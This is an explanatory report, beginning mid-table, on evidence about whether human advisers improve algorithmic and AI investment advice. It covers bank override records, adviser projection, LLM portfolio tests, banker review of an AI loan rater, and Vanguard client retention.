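| Volatility | 6% | +0.53 points | Yes |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.45 | −0.061 | Yes |
| Yearly alpha | not given | −0.93 points | Yes |

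Clients with ideas took more risk, with no clear gain in returns. Their volatility was about 8% higher in relative terms, and their Sharpe ratio was about 13% lower. The estimated difference in returns is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about half a percentage point a year worse to a third of a point better.

These differences should not be read as the effect of an override, because clients who bring ideas to a meeting have chosen to do so and differ from the others in how they invest. They bought securities 3.3 times a year, against 1.4 for the others, and made a third of their purchases without consulting the adviser, against a fifth. The figures in the table cover the whole portfolio, including whatever the client bought alone, so some of the lower Sharpe ratio must come from trades that did not involve the adviser. The regressions do not show how much. The study also has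 no counterfactual portfolio. The other clients did not hold only the standard products, since 39% of their recommendations also came from outside the list.

Even if pandering caused the entire difference of 0.061, it would have done little damage to the bank's clients as a whole. Only 7.6% of clients brought an idea, so the average client's Sharpe ratio would have fallen by less than 0.005, from 0.45. The harm to the client with the Daimler shares could still be large.

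The bank's standard was also a poor one, since its own balanced funds charged an average of 2.28% a year. A client who refused one and bought a cheap index fund instead would very likely have done better, but the portfolios contained almost no index funds. Excluding the bank's own balanced funds, the funds that clients asked for were slightly more expensive than the ones that advisers recommended unprompted, at the same level of risk.

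Later research suggests some clients do gain when an adviser leaves the expensive product out. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) studied 27,000 meetings at a large German bank. Advisers were less likely to recommend costly in-house funds to men than to women, and more likely to give men a rebate on sales fees. The researchers think advisers treated gender as a rough sign of financial knowledge. Clients who seem likely to object may get a riskier portfolio or a cheaper one, depending on what the adviser expects them to object to.

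Hackethal's study has remained a working paper since 2018, and no later version seems to have appeared.

### Advisers who recommend what they own

The German minutes record what clients asked for. They are less informative about what advisers believe, which is the other main cause of departures.

Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero studied this in *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), using records of more than 5,900 Canadian advisers and 581,000 clients between 1999 and 2012. The asset manager Alpha Architect summarises the results. Clients' observable traits, including age, income and stated risk tolerance, together explained only 12% of the variation in the share of their money held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Among adviser traits, the best predictor of how much risk a client took was how much risk the adviser took with their own money.

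A bold client may seek out a bold adviser, in which case the adviser has not changed the client's choices. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2016 draft; published in a journal in 2021) addressed this problem by following clients whose adviser died, retired or resigned. The firm typically moved all of that adviser's clients to another adviser, so the clients had not chosen the new one. These switches made it possible to separate each client's lasting preferences from the adviser's influence. Clients' preferences mattered, but accounting for them did not reduce the advisers' effect by much.

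The draft covers two Canadian firms whose advisers could recommend any mutual fund. It compares the trades of 3,276 advisers in their own accounts with those of 488,263 clients. Both groups bought funds that had recently done well, overwhelmingly chose actively managed funds, and paid high fees, with average expense ratios of 2.43% for the advisers and 2.36% for the clients. Both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than expected given their exposure to the market.

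Linnainmaa and colleagues argue that most advisers who sold expensive funds believed in them and weren't simply after the commission. The advisers held such funds themselves, which could have been a sales pitch, but they kept buying them after they had left the industry and had no clients to impress. They would even have done better by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. Pressure from the employer doesn't explain much either. Clients' own traits explained 1.0% of the differences in how strongly clients chased past returns, adding the firm raised this to 1.1%, and adding the individual adviser raised it to 16.5%.

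Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the returns, before fees, on the advisers' own portfolios. Clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.2 percentage points less than clients of the top tenth. Some of this gap is probably luck, because advisers and their clients often held the same funds in the same years, so their returns rose and fell together.

These Canadian advisers had no standard portfolio to depart from, so their behaviour shows what happens when advisers have complete freedom. Advisers at the German bank had much less freedom, and differences between them mattered less. When Hackethal and colleagues added the adviser's identity to their analysis, the explained share of the variation in whether a recommendation came from the standard list rose only from 17% to 21%. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure different things, but it is what one would expect if a standard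 list limits the influence of advisers' personal opinions.

Honest but mistaken advisers are a harder problem for a hybrid service than greedy ones, because a firm can change how it pays advisers more easily than it can change what they believe. An adviser who sincerely thinks the software is too cautious may move every client into a riskier portfolio.

### Would an AI have the same bias?

If advisers see their clients as versions of themselves, software that owns no portfolio might give better advice. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, tested this with descriptions of ten fictional clients. In late 2019 and early 2020, 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe chose from seven portfolios, numbered from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest), and recommended one to each client. The researchers later gave the same task to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. One version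 of the prompt described a human adviser, including the adviser's age, gender and personal investments, and the other did not.

The advisers also reported their own and their real clients' holdings. They had 41% of their own money in stocks, while their clients had 28%. An adviser whose own share in stocks was one standard deviation higher tended to have clients whose share was 0.3 standard deviations higher. This tendency to treat one's own preferences as the client's, called projection, was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

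The fictional clients are a better test of projection, because every adviser saw the same ten and none could have attracted like-minded clients. Projection was much weaker in this test. The advisers mostly responded to the facts about the client. Their own holdings mattered mainly at the top of the risk scale, where advisers who took a lot of risk themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Some of the pattern among real clients may therefore come from clients being matched with like-minded advisers.

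ChatGPT's recommendations showed almost no projection. Gemini's showed strong projection when the prompt described an adviser and hardly any when it didn't. Both models were more cautious than the humans, whose recommendations averaged 3.68 on the seven-point scale. Without the description of an adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 below the human average and Gemini's was 1.15 below it. The models are now at least a year old, and the large difference between them suggests that the results would not fully generalize to other models.

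Baeckström and Matkovskyy regard the caution as a costly error. By their calculation, moving a client one step down the scale lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year and changes long-run volatility by only about 0.35 points. That estimate depends on very generous assumptions about the reward for risk, which imply that each extra point of volatility earns about three points of return. In the earlier example of the 80% and 60% portfolios, each extra point of volatility earned a quarter of a point of return. With a reward that small, a more cautious recommendation gives up far less return for each point of volatility it removes. Since the clients were fictional, nobody knows which portfolio would have suited them, and the human average used as a reference point may be too risky.

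The two researchers propose that an AI draft the portfolio and that advisers be able to override it when the AI handles details about the client badly. Hybrid services work this way, but the experiment did not test the arrangement, because the advisers never saw an AI's draft. If they had, those who like risk might have added risk to the AI's cautious recommendations, either for good reasons or simply out of personal preference, and both kinds of change would look the same in the records.

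### What the questionnaire leaves out

Advisers can have good reasons to change a standard portfolio, even though the departures described so far look unimpressive. For example, a client may give contradictory answers, saying that she can't bear to lose money and also that she wants the highest possible growth. *Digital Advice Platforms* (Wink, 2019), an outline by a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, reports that FINRA found some firms average such answers, some use the more cautious one, and others ask the client what she meant. FINRA called averaging a poor practice because it can leave her with more risk than she can tolerate. Using the cautious answer is safer but may not be what she wants either, so FINRA preferred asking. Software can ask a follow-up question too, but a person may be better at noticing that she misunderstood the first one. Wink also reports that the Massachusetts securities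 regulator worried that robo-advisers cannot tell whether the user is a child or an adult with diminished mental capacity.

Assets held elsewhere can change the right portfolio by a lot. For example, the 45-year-old with $200,000 in the service and a target of 80% in stocks might also own $100,000 of her employer's shares in another account. If the target is meant to cover all her savings, she should have $240,000 in stocks out of $300,000. She already has $100,000, so the service should hold $140,000 in stocks, which is 70% of the account. An adviser who learns about the shares and cuts the account from 80% to 70% has therefore brought her total savings to the algorithm's target. But in a year when stocks do well, the account will earn less than it would have at 80%, so the override will appear in the records as a loss.

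Tax is another reason to depart from the standard portfolio. Suppose the same client arrives with a fund worth $50,000 that she bought for $20,000, and the standard portfolio would replace it with an index fund that costs half a percentage point less a year. At a tax rate of 15%, selling the old fund costs her $4,500 now, and the cheaper fund saves her $250 a year. She would need 18 years to get the money back, ignoring growth and the tax she might have to pay later anyway. Keeping the old fund may well be sensible, although it leaves her less diversified if the fund is narrow.

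A subtler problem arises when a robo-adviser sells a married client's losing investments to reduce her tax. Under American law, she can't deduct the loss if she or her husband buys substantially the same investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Software with access only to her account can sell a fund at a loss in the same week that he buys it, which makes her lose the deduction. FINRA warned about this case in a passage that appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*. An adviser who knows the couple can switch off the automatic tax-loss selling for one of them.

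Clients can make some adjustments without an adviser. Depending on the type of account, Vanguard may let clients of its digital service exclude a particular company's stock or choose a portfolio that uses environmental and social criteria. The person who owns her employer's shares can therefore exclude that stock herself, if she thinks of it, though this solves only part of the problem.

The standard portfolio is also only one firm's opinion. Cerulli used seven digital tools to generate a retirement portfolio for the same hypothetical 27-year-old, and the share in stocks ranged from 51% to 90%, according to the reprint in Hedge Fund Alpha. An adviser who moves this client from 90% to 70% in stocks departs widely from one firm's algorithm but stays well within the range of the seven tools. The size of a departure is therefore weak evidence that the adviser made a mistake.

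Some evidence suggests that tailoring helps. According to Alpha Architect, Foerster and colleagues found that only two factors were associated with better client results, an older adviser and more customised portfolios. But this is a correlation across advisers, and better advisers may customise more. Tailoring also didn't make the average adviser worth the price. Advised clients paid 2.57% a year in total, while a family of Canadian funds that automatically adjusts its mix of investments as retirement approaches charged 1.02%.

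No study has counted how many departures rest on facts like the employer's shares, how many on a client's enthusiasm for Daimler, and how many on the adviser's own taste for risk. The German minutes came closest, because the law made advisers write down their reasons. But the researchers could identify a client's idea only when the adviser mentioned it, and an adviser who wants to please a client can write that the purchase improves diversification.

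## Do bankers and analysts improve AI investment recommendations?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment at a German savings bank, bankers departed from the AI's advice in about 30% of cases, and their changes did not make the advice more accurate. But customers were more likely to follow advice when they knew that a banker had been involved. The investments were loans to individuals, so neither result carries over directly to hybrid wealth managers' portfolios.

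### How the bankers used the AI's rating

In 2021 the bank was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. For the experiment, the researchers used old loans from a large online lending platform, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million of these loans to predict default from seven facts, including the interest rate, the size of the loan, and the borrower's income and job. The network predicted correctly for 73% of loans outside its training data. It recommended investing when the expected payoff was higher than from keeping the money, and it put each loan into one of seven risk categories.

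Twenty-seven experienced bankers then judged ten loans each, drawn at random from a set of 24. They saw the same seven facts as the AI. For each loan, they rated the risk and recommended investing or refusing, then saw the AI's risk rating and answered again. A recommendation was correct if it was to invest in a loan that the borrower repaid or to refuse one that ended in default. For each banker, the researchers randomly picked one recommendation made before seeing the AI's rating and one made after, and paid €10 for each that was correct.

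The rating brought the bankers only partly into line with the AI. Their recommendations matched the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw the rating and in 70% of the 270 cases afterwards. Their risk ratings were on average 1.4 categories away from the AI's at first and 0.9 at the end.

The other 30% are departures but not strict overrides, because the bankers never saw the AI's recommendation on whether to invest. The researchers withheld it so that the bankers would think about the risk rating instead of copying an answer. Withholding it matters for borderline loans. One borrower wanted a three-year renovation loan at 19.99% interest. Under the experiment's rules, €100 would grow to €173 if the borrower repaid, so investing made sense as long as the chance of default was below 42%. The AI rated the risk as moderate, a category that runs from 40% to 60%, and recommended investing, so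 its own estimate must have been near the bottom of that range. A banker who accepted the rating and assumed a 50% risk would have declined to invest.

The bankers' final advice was 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, with a p-value of 0.23. If bankers truly made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large 23% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice in this setting. The p-value also makes it possible to work out which differences fit the data. With 27 bankers, it corresponds to a gap of about 1.23 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.03 / 1.23 ≈ 0.024. The 95% confidence interval is then

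−0.03 ± 2.06 × 0.024, or about −0.08 to +0.02.

The bankers may have improved accuracy by two percentage points, but the experiment was too small to rule out a loss of eight points.

Each recommendation was a yes or a no, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If the bankers were right in a share *w* of the disagreements, their accuracy on the same loans differs from the AI's by 0.30 × (*w* − (1 − *w*)). Setting this equal to −0.03 gives *w* = 0.45, with a range of roughly 0.37 to 0.53. The bankers were therefore right in a little less than half of the disagreements, and tossing a coin to settle each one would probably have worked as well.

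The bankers had little chance to do better, because they had no private information about the borrowers and spent only about ten minutes on the whole task. The experiment therefore tested only their judgement of credit risk. It also does not show whether the AI made the bankers more accurate, because the paper does not report how accurate they were before they saw the rating.

### How customers responded to a banker's involvement

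In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers at two of the bank's branches. The analysis covers 130 of these customers. For each of ten loans, they received €100 and chose whether to invest or keep it, first without advice and then with advice. At least one customer in ten would win a lottery and be paid according to one of these decisions, so customers had some financial stake in their choices.

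The researchers randomly assigned 45 customers to advice from the AI, 42 to advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and 43 to advice described only as coming from a banker. The third group received exactly the same advice as the second, but the researchers didn't mention the AI to them. No group received advice that a banker had produced alone.

Customers in both banker groups saw the answer that bankers had given most often for each loan, presented as one banker's work. The bank wanted all customers in a group to get identical advice, and the researchers wanted typical advice. But choosing the most common answer filters out the unusual judgements that a real client could get from a single banker. The most common answer differed from the AI's recommendation on two loans out of ten, while individual bankers differed from it in 30% of cases.

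Some odd advice still got through. The bankers rated the default risk of loans 5 and 10 as "high", meaning a 60% to 80% chance of default, but the recommendation was to invest in both. The loans had interest rates below 10%, so an investor who believed the ratings could not expect to make money.

The table shows all ten loans. The last column applies the paper's payoff formula, in which a default wipes out the full €100.

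| Loan | Interest rate and term | AI's advice | Bankers' advice | Same risk rating? | Outcome | Value of €100 invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.25%, 5 years | Refuse | Refuse | No | Repaid | €231 |
| 2 | 7.26%, 3 years | Invest | Invest | Yes | Repaid | €123 |
| 3 | 5.32%, 3 years | Invest | Invest | Yes | Repaid | €117 |
| 4 | 10.99%, 3 years | Invest | Invest | No | Repaid | €137 |
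| 5 | 9.99%, 3 years | Invest | Invest | No | Default | €0 |
| 6 | 21.99%, 5 years | Refuse | Refuse | Yes | Default | €0 |
| 7 | 15.41%, 5 years | Refuse | Refuse | Yes | Default | €0 |
| 8 | 19.99%, 3 years | Invest | Refuse | No | Repaid | €173 |
| 9 | 15.99%, 5 years | Refuse | Invest | No | Repaid | €210 |
| 10 | 7.69%, 3 years | Invest | Invest | No | Repaid | €125 |

Each source was right about seven loans out of ten. The bankers' two changes cancelled out because they were wrong about loan 8 and right about loan 9.

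Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with AI than from the AI alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 25 points. On the four loans where both groups saw the same recommendation and rating, 79% of decisions matched the advice in the banker-with-AI group and 68% in the AI-only group.

Customers told only about a banker followed the advice roughly as often as those told about a banker with AI. The estimate was 5 points higher for the banker alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The banker seems to have persuaded people, rather than the idea of a human and a machine checking each other.

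The effect was 21.3 points on riskier loans and 9.4 points on safer ones, and only the first is clearly different from zero. Yang and colleagues infer that people rely more on a human when they are uncertain. They may be right, but the gap between the two estimates is about 12 points with a standard error of roughly 9, so the evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the main effect.

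The groups also read different descriptions of their adviser. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's commission was designed to serve their financial interest and that the banker had no incentive to mislead them. The AI group read no such assurance, which may account for some of the 15.5 points.

### Did the customers really earn 45% more?

Yang and colleagues report that payoffs were 44.92% higher in the banker-with-AI group than in the AI group. The figure comes from a regression on log(payoff + 1) with a coefficient of 0.371 (e^0.371 ≈ 1.449), so it does not mean 45% more euros. On this scale, a default that leaves the customer with nothing scores log(1) = 0, keeping the €100 scores 4.62, and the best loan, which paid €231, scores 5.45. Avoiding a €100 loss therefore counts more than five times as much as gaining €131.

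If about 8 in every 100 customers refused a loan that defaults instead of investing in it, that would be enough to produce a rise of 0.371 (0.371 / 4.62 ≈ 0.08). The change would be worth €8 per decision, or about 7% of the average final payoff of €111.

The estimate also rests on only four loans. The regression adjusts for each combination of loan and advice, so in effect it compares the two groups only where they saw the same recommendation and risk rating, which happened on loans 2, 3, 6 and 7. The advice was right on all four, so people who followed it more often would earn more. On the other six loans, each source was right only three times.

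The table can be used to estimate the value of the extra trust across all ten loans. Following the bankers' advice, rather than doing the opposite, gained €100 on loan 6 but lost €131 on loan 1, and gained about €10.80 per loan on average. If an extra 15.5 customers in every 100 followed the advice on every loan, the average payoff would rise by 0.155 × €10.80 ≈ €1.70, or about 1.5%. The same calculation for the four loans behind the reported result gives €9.30.

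The general formula is

**change in average payoff = increase in following × average gain from following.**

If the advice is bad, the average gain is negative and extra trust makes customers poorer. On loan 5, both sources recommended investing, but the borrower defaulted. An extra 15.5 followers in every 100 would have lowered the average payoff on that loan by €15.50. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop may lead people to rely too much on poor advice, and they caution against applying their result where the AI is unreliable.

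Advice did not raise payoffs either. Across all three groups, the average fell from €115.15 before advice to €110.82 after it. Loan 1 probably explains much of the fall, because it was the most profitable of the ten and both the bankers and the AI told customers to refuse it. Investing in every loan would have averaged €112, compared with €111 for following the bankers' advice and €107 for following the AI's. Ten loans are far too few to judge an adviser, though. If the borrower on loan 1 had defaulted, investing in every loan would have averaged only €88.

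The payoff formula also overstates the possible gains and losses. It assumes that interest compounds for the full term, which turns €100 into €231 on loan 1, but the borrower's monthly instalments add up to about €153 for every €100 lent. A borrower who defaults has often repaid part of the loan first.

The paper does not give each group's average payoff in euros, but readers could calculate it from the data files that Yang and colleagues published with the article in *Management Science*.

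Portfolios differ from these loans in ways that could make trust more or less valuable. Each loan customer made a single yes-or-no decision, with no diversification to gain or lose, and never had to hold an investment through a falling market, which is when a trusted adviser might help most. With portfolios, following advice more closely can change how much risk people take without making them better investors. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that among 400 Korean pension savers, about 37% of the difference between two AI-generated portfolios carried over into their final choices, with no detectable difference in Sharpe ratios.

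### Why a human name raises trust

A banker's involvement could persuade customers because they think it makes the advice more accurate, or because they feel more comfortable when a person endorses it. Psychologists call the second influence a peripheral cue, because it works through something other than the content of the message.

To separate the two, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in the summer of 2024 with 100 German-speaking participants, and analysed 87 of them. Everyone saw the same ten loans as the bank's customers, with the same advice, whether the label named an AI or a banker who had used one. Everyone read that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The two descriptions of the adviser were about the same length, and neither mentioned commission.

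Participants followed the advice 7.1 percentage points more often when the label included a banker. This is less than half the 15.5-point increase at the bank, although the difference between the two experiments could be chance (p = 0.14). Since the online version removed the differences in advice and most of those in wording, 7 points may be the better estimate of the effect of naming a banker. The online participants were also younger, and by 2024 many people had used a chatbot, which almost none of the bank's customers could have done in 2021. Attitudes may have shifted again since then.

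Before learning which type of adviser they had, participants guessed how accurate each type would be. On average they expected 65% accuracy from a banker, 69% from an AI and 76% from a banker with AI. But adjusting for these expectations barely changed the effect of the label, which suggests that the effect had little to do with beliefs about accuracy.

The researchers also measured emotional trust by asking how comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the adviser. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust mainly among people who were unsure of their first decisions. People with more emotional trust also followed the advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker acts mostly as a peripheral cue that reassures people when they are uncertain.

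The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. When the researchers adjusted for emotional trust, the effect of the label fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points, so most of it remained unexplained. They tested five possible explanations, and emotional trust was the only one that clearly depended on uncertainty. That result had a p-value of about 0.01, which would just miss the usual 5% standard after a simple correction for five tests. The researchers also asked about trust after participants had made their decisions, and people may report trusting an adviser because they have just followed that adviser.

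The two experiments show that a human reviewer can make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. A hybrid firm may benefit from this even if its advisers only reassure clients. Clients' trust in a reviewed recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the review improved it.

### Adding analysts' opinions to AI stock picks

Stock analysts provide a test closer to portfolio management. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (Caner, Capponi and colleagues, 2026) reports a backtest, a simulation of how a strategy would have performed in the past. Two AI tools picked stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One, a version of ChatGPT, wrote selection rules once a year based on each company's size, valuation and recent share-price performance. The other, a smaller language model called FinBERT, scored news articles every month. A statistical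 method then set how much of each selected stock to hold.

The researchers gave analysts' published recommendations a vote alongside the AI tools to find out what people could add. The analysts did not see the AI's choices or decide whether to change them. The backtest can therefore show whether analysts' opinions contain information that the AI tools miss, but not whether analysts would be good reviewers.

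The results are mixed. For each way of picking stocks, the table gives the highest Sharpe ratio among 18 ways of dividing the money between those stocks.

| Who picks the stocks | October 2021 to April 2024 | November 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (S&P 500 index) | 0.27 | 2.09 |
| Analysts | 0.21 | 3.54 |
| ChatGPT | 0.62 | 1.16 |
| ChatGPT and analysts | 0.37 | 2.76 |
| ChatGPT and FinBERT | 1.09 | 8.16 |
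| ChatGPT, FinBERT and analysts | 0.11 | 1.42 |

Analysts improved ChatGPT's best result in the shorter period, when the market rose strongly, but worsened it in the longer one, which included the market's fall in 2022. In the longer period, they still improved all six portfolios that aimed for a fixed return at the lowest possible risk, but worsened the other twelve. Adding analysts to the two AI tools working together sharply lowered the best result in both periods.

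Caner and colleagues blame the behavioural and emotional biases of human analysts, but the voting rule suggests a simpler explanation. With two AI tools, a stock normally enters the portfolio only if both pick it. With the analysts as a third voter, any two votes are enough. Every stock that both AI tools chose stays in the portfolio, so the analysts cannot veto a bad pick and can only help to add more stocks. Any third voter would loosen the rule in this way. A fairer test would compare the analysts with a third AI tool, or even with random picks.

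The selection stage also discards much of what analysts know. It forwards stocks with a "sell" signal as well as those with a "buy" signal, and the statistical method then determines whether to hold each one or bet against it. The portfolio could therefore end up holding shares in a company that an analyst had correctly warned against.

The large drop in the Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 0.11 could also be due to chance. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years is roughly 1/√*T*, which is about 0.6 for the 31-month period and 1.4 for the six-month one. The researchers also picked the best of the 18 portfolios after seeing how all of them had performed, which inflates the ratio in every row except the index. An investor should not expect to see the six-month ratio of 8.16 again.

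### Giving analysts an AI assistant

AI can also affect professionals' judgement by changing the material they work from. In December 2023 FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added a generative AI assistant to the platform that many stock analysts use. The assistant answers questions in plain language, draws charts and analyses portfolios. In *Generative AI for Analysts*, Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) studied how analysts' reports changed after the launch, using 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. They compared the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that did not.

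After the launch, the FactSet reports became richer than the others. They drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts.

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts with a lot to process, such as those who covered a complex set of companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to forecast earnings from the same visible information, and its accuracy did not fall, so the information itself probably had not got worse. Xue and colleagues argue that the AI made it easier to gather evidence but left analysts with more conflicting signals to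 weigh in the same time.

Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet, but not which analysts had used the assistant. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the reports before and after the launch came from a somewhat different mix of analysts. The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between analysts and found no similar change for three rival data platforms, which makes the result more credible. They note that other studies have found that AI tools improve forecasts and investment returns, and claim only that accuracy suffers when analysts are overloaded.

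Analysts seem unconvinced that AI makes them more accurate. In a survey that Xue and colleagues cite, 9% said it improved their forecasts, while 55% had concerns about accuracy or bias.

An adviser in a hybrid service might have the same difficulty if the software supplied pages of supporting analysis with every proposed portfolio. The bankers in the German experiment saw only seven facts and one rating per loan, so information overload probably doesn't explain why they were right less than half the time when they departed from the AI.

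## What do advisers add when they leave the portfolio to the algorithm?

At a large American hybrid service, human advisers had almost no effect on what their clients owned but a clear effect on how long those clients stayed. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, followed about 50,000 clients of the service between 2014 and 2018. They identified it as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services in the 2023 version of the study. They divided the advisers into two halves by how well each adviser kept clients, and clients of the better half were about 25% less likely to quit in any given month.

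The average client was 64, and half had more than $479,000 in the service. An algorithm chose and managed the portfolio, while the adviser explained it, reassured the client, and helped with matters such as tax and debt. Overrides therefore contribute almost nothing to the average effect of review here, and the study is about how advisers affect client behaviour.

### How the study compared advisers

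The service matched each new client with an adviser who was free for the first call and had room for more clients, so the assignment was close to random. Clients of the better half of advisers had similar wealth, portfolios and past returns when they joined to clients of the other half. They were about a year younger and slightly more likely to be women (42% against 38%), but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

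The study scores each adviser separately for each client, using a leave-one-out retention rate:

**retention rate = the adviser's other clients who stayed / all of the adviser's other clients**

An adviser's score for each client is the share of the adviser's other clients who stayed. If an adviser has 101 clients and five quit, the score is 96 out of 100 for a client who quit and 95 out of 100 for a client who stayed. Leaving the client out matters most for advisers with few clients, because otherwise one departure could noticeably lower the score, and the low score would then appear to predict that departure. The method works slightly against finding an effect, since the same adviser has a higher score for clients who quit than for clients who stayed.

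Advisers with scores above the median count as high-retention and the rest as low-retention. Steve Utkus, a co-author who used to lead investor research at Vanguard, called this measure of adviser quality "very imperfect" in an interview on the Rational Reminder podcast (*Episode 336*).

### The same portfolios but different quit rates

Greig and colleagues found that the adviser's identity explained virtually none of the variation in clients' returns beyond what the market and each client's share in stocks already explained, which suggests that advisers had little influence on investments. Identity had mattered much more among the Canadian advisers, who had no standard portfolio. The two tests use different outcomes, but one would expect a large contrast when software chooses the portfolio. Utkus told Rational Reminder that Vanguard's limits on customising portfolios also ruled out changes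 based on an adviser's personal beliefs.

Clients' decisions to stay did depend on the adviser. After one year, 96.2% of the clients of high-retention advisers were still enrolled, against 95.5% of the others. After three years, the figures were 90.6% and 86.8%, so the better advisers had kept about four more clients out of every hundred. The difference was largest after poor returns:

| Clients who quit each month, per 10,000 | Low-retention advisers | High-retention advisers | Difference |
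|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 47.3 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| After a month of gains | 44.7 | 34.5 | 10.2 |
| After a month of losses | 58.4 | 35.3 | 23.1 |
| Average return since joining is positive | 44.2 | 33.5 | 10.7 |
| Average return since joining is negative | 62.0 | 43.2 | 18.8 |

A losing month made clients of low-retention advisers 31% more likely to quit but hardly affected other advisers' clients. When the study instead uses clients' average return since joining, the extra protection from a good adviser falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The data also include no crash like that of 2008, so nobody knows whether these advisers could have kept clients invested through one.

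These results are relevant to the risk that banning overrides would drive clients away. Vanguard's experience suggests that advisers can keep clients without changing portfolios much, but it doesn't show how many more would have stayed if advisers had been freer to make changes.

### What the high-retention advisers did differently

The service logged every meeting between clients and advisers. Clients of high-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with them, and clients of low-retention advisers spent 115. The extra 18 minutes came from meetings the adviser arranged, mostly in addition to the regular check-ins the firm required.

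High-retention advisers spent more time with their clients when markets were doing well, while low-retention advisers did so when markets were doing badly. By then, the extra attention wasn't enough to close the gap in retention.

Clients of low-retention advisers also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401. Time on the phone app, which people used mainly to check their balance, showed no such difference. According to Utkus, the clients spent the extra time on pages that explain how the firm manages money. If so, they were looking for an explanation their adviser hadn't given them.

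The exit surveys are consistent with this. More than 95% of the clients who left gave a reason. The most common was wanting to manage their own money, at 29%, and another 6% disagreed with the firm's investment approach. Both reasons were more common among clients of low-retention advisers, while clients of high-retention advisers more often complained about cost or performance. Part of that difference may arise because these figures are shares of departures. If good advisers prevent departures over the investment approach, complaints about cost will make up a larger share of the rest, even if no more clients leave over cost.

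The evidence on meetings is weaker than the evidence on quitting because the service assigned advisers almost at random but did not assign meetings. Advisers who call more often may also be clearer or more likeable, so a firm that ordered all its advisers to add 18 minutes per client might see much less improvement.

### A model of why clients stay

To estimate what a better adviser is worth, Greig and colleagues built a model in which a client decides every month whether to stay with the service or leave and manage her own money. She may stay because she expects a higher return than she could earn alone, or because she values other benefits, such as tax planning or the comfort of having someone to call. In the model, these other benefits are worth a fixed amount to her each month.

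The client does not know how much extra return the service earns, so she revises her estimate after each month:

**new *m* = *m* + [*k* / (τ + *k*)] × (*r* − *m*)**

Here *m* is her current estimate of the extra monthly return, and *r* is the extra return in the latest month. Her confidence in the estimate, τ, is one divided by the variance of her belief. The information in a single month's return, *k*, is one divided by the variance of monthly returns. Each month adds *k* to τ, so she becomes more confident and reacts less to new results.

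If her initial confidence is worth *n* months of data, the fraction in brackets is 1/(*n* + 1). Greig and colleagues estimate that initial confidence is worth about 235 months (20 years) of performance data for clients of high-retention advisers and about 140 months (12 years) for clients of low-retention advisers.

Suppose both kinds of client start out expecting the service to add 2.5% a year to their returns, and in the first month it does 3 percentage points worse than they would have done alone. The client of the high-retention adviser gives that month a weight of 1/236 and lowers her estimate of the annual gain by about 0.16 points. The other client gives it a weight of 1/141 and lowers hers by about 0.27 points. After several bad months, the second client is more likely to decide the service isn't worth having.

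The researchers chose the values that best reproduced how many clients remained in each of their first 15 months, separately for each type of adviser and for good and bad returns. Besides the difference in confidence, they found that a high-retention adviser provides an extra benefit equal to 30 basis points of return a year, about what the service charged.

Altogether, a client with a low-retention adviser would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of her initial wealth to be as well off as a client with a high-retention one. For the median client, who has $479,000, that is about $46,000. The extra monthly benefit of a high-retention adviser would alone be worth 8.9% of her wealth, and the extra confidence alone about 0.4%. Reassurance seems to matter more than information, as with the bank customers who trusted advice more when a banker was involved.

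### How much the estimates depend on the assumptions

The difference in quit rates comes almost directly from the data, but the value of 9.6% of wealth depends heavily on the model. A rough reconstruction shows why.

In the model, the chance that a client quits in a given month is 1 / (1 + e^(*C*/η)), where *C* is the value to her of staying and η measures how random people's decisions are. Greig and colleagues assume that the average client will invest for 180 months (15 years), so for a client who is fairly sure of her beliefs, *C* is roughly 180 times the sum of the extra monthly return and the monthly benefit from the service. They set the extra return at 0.21% a month and estimate the benefit from a service with a low-retention adviser at 0.396%, which gives *C* ≈ 180 × 0.00606 ≈ 1.09. With their η of 0.201, the chance of quitting is 0.44% a month, which matches the data.

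A benefit of 0.396% a month is nearly 4.8% of the client's wealth a year. For the median client, that is about $23,000 a year on top of any investment gain, from a service that charged about $1,400. This estimate is for the *less* effective advisers. Clients are unlikely to have valued tax planning and reassurance so highly. Inertia is a more likely explanation. Some clients stay because leaving takes effort or because they rarely think about it, but in the model, staying counts as evidence that they enjoy the service.

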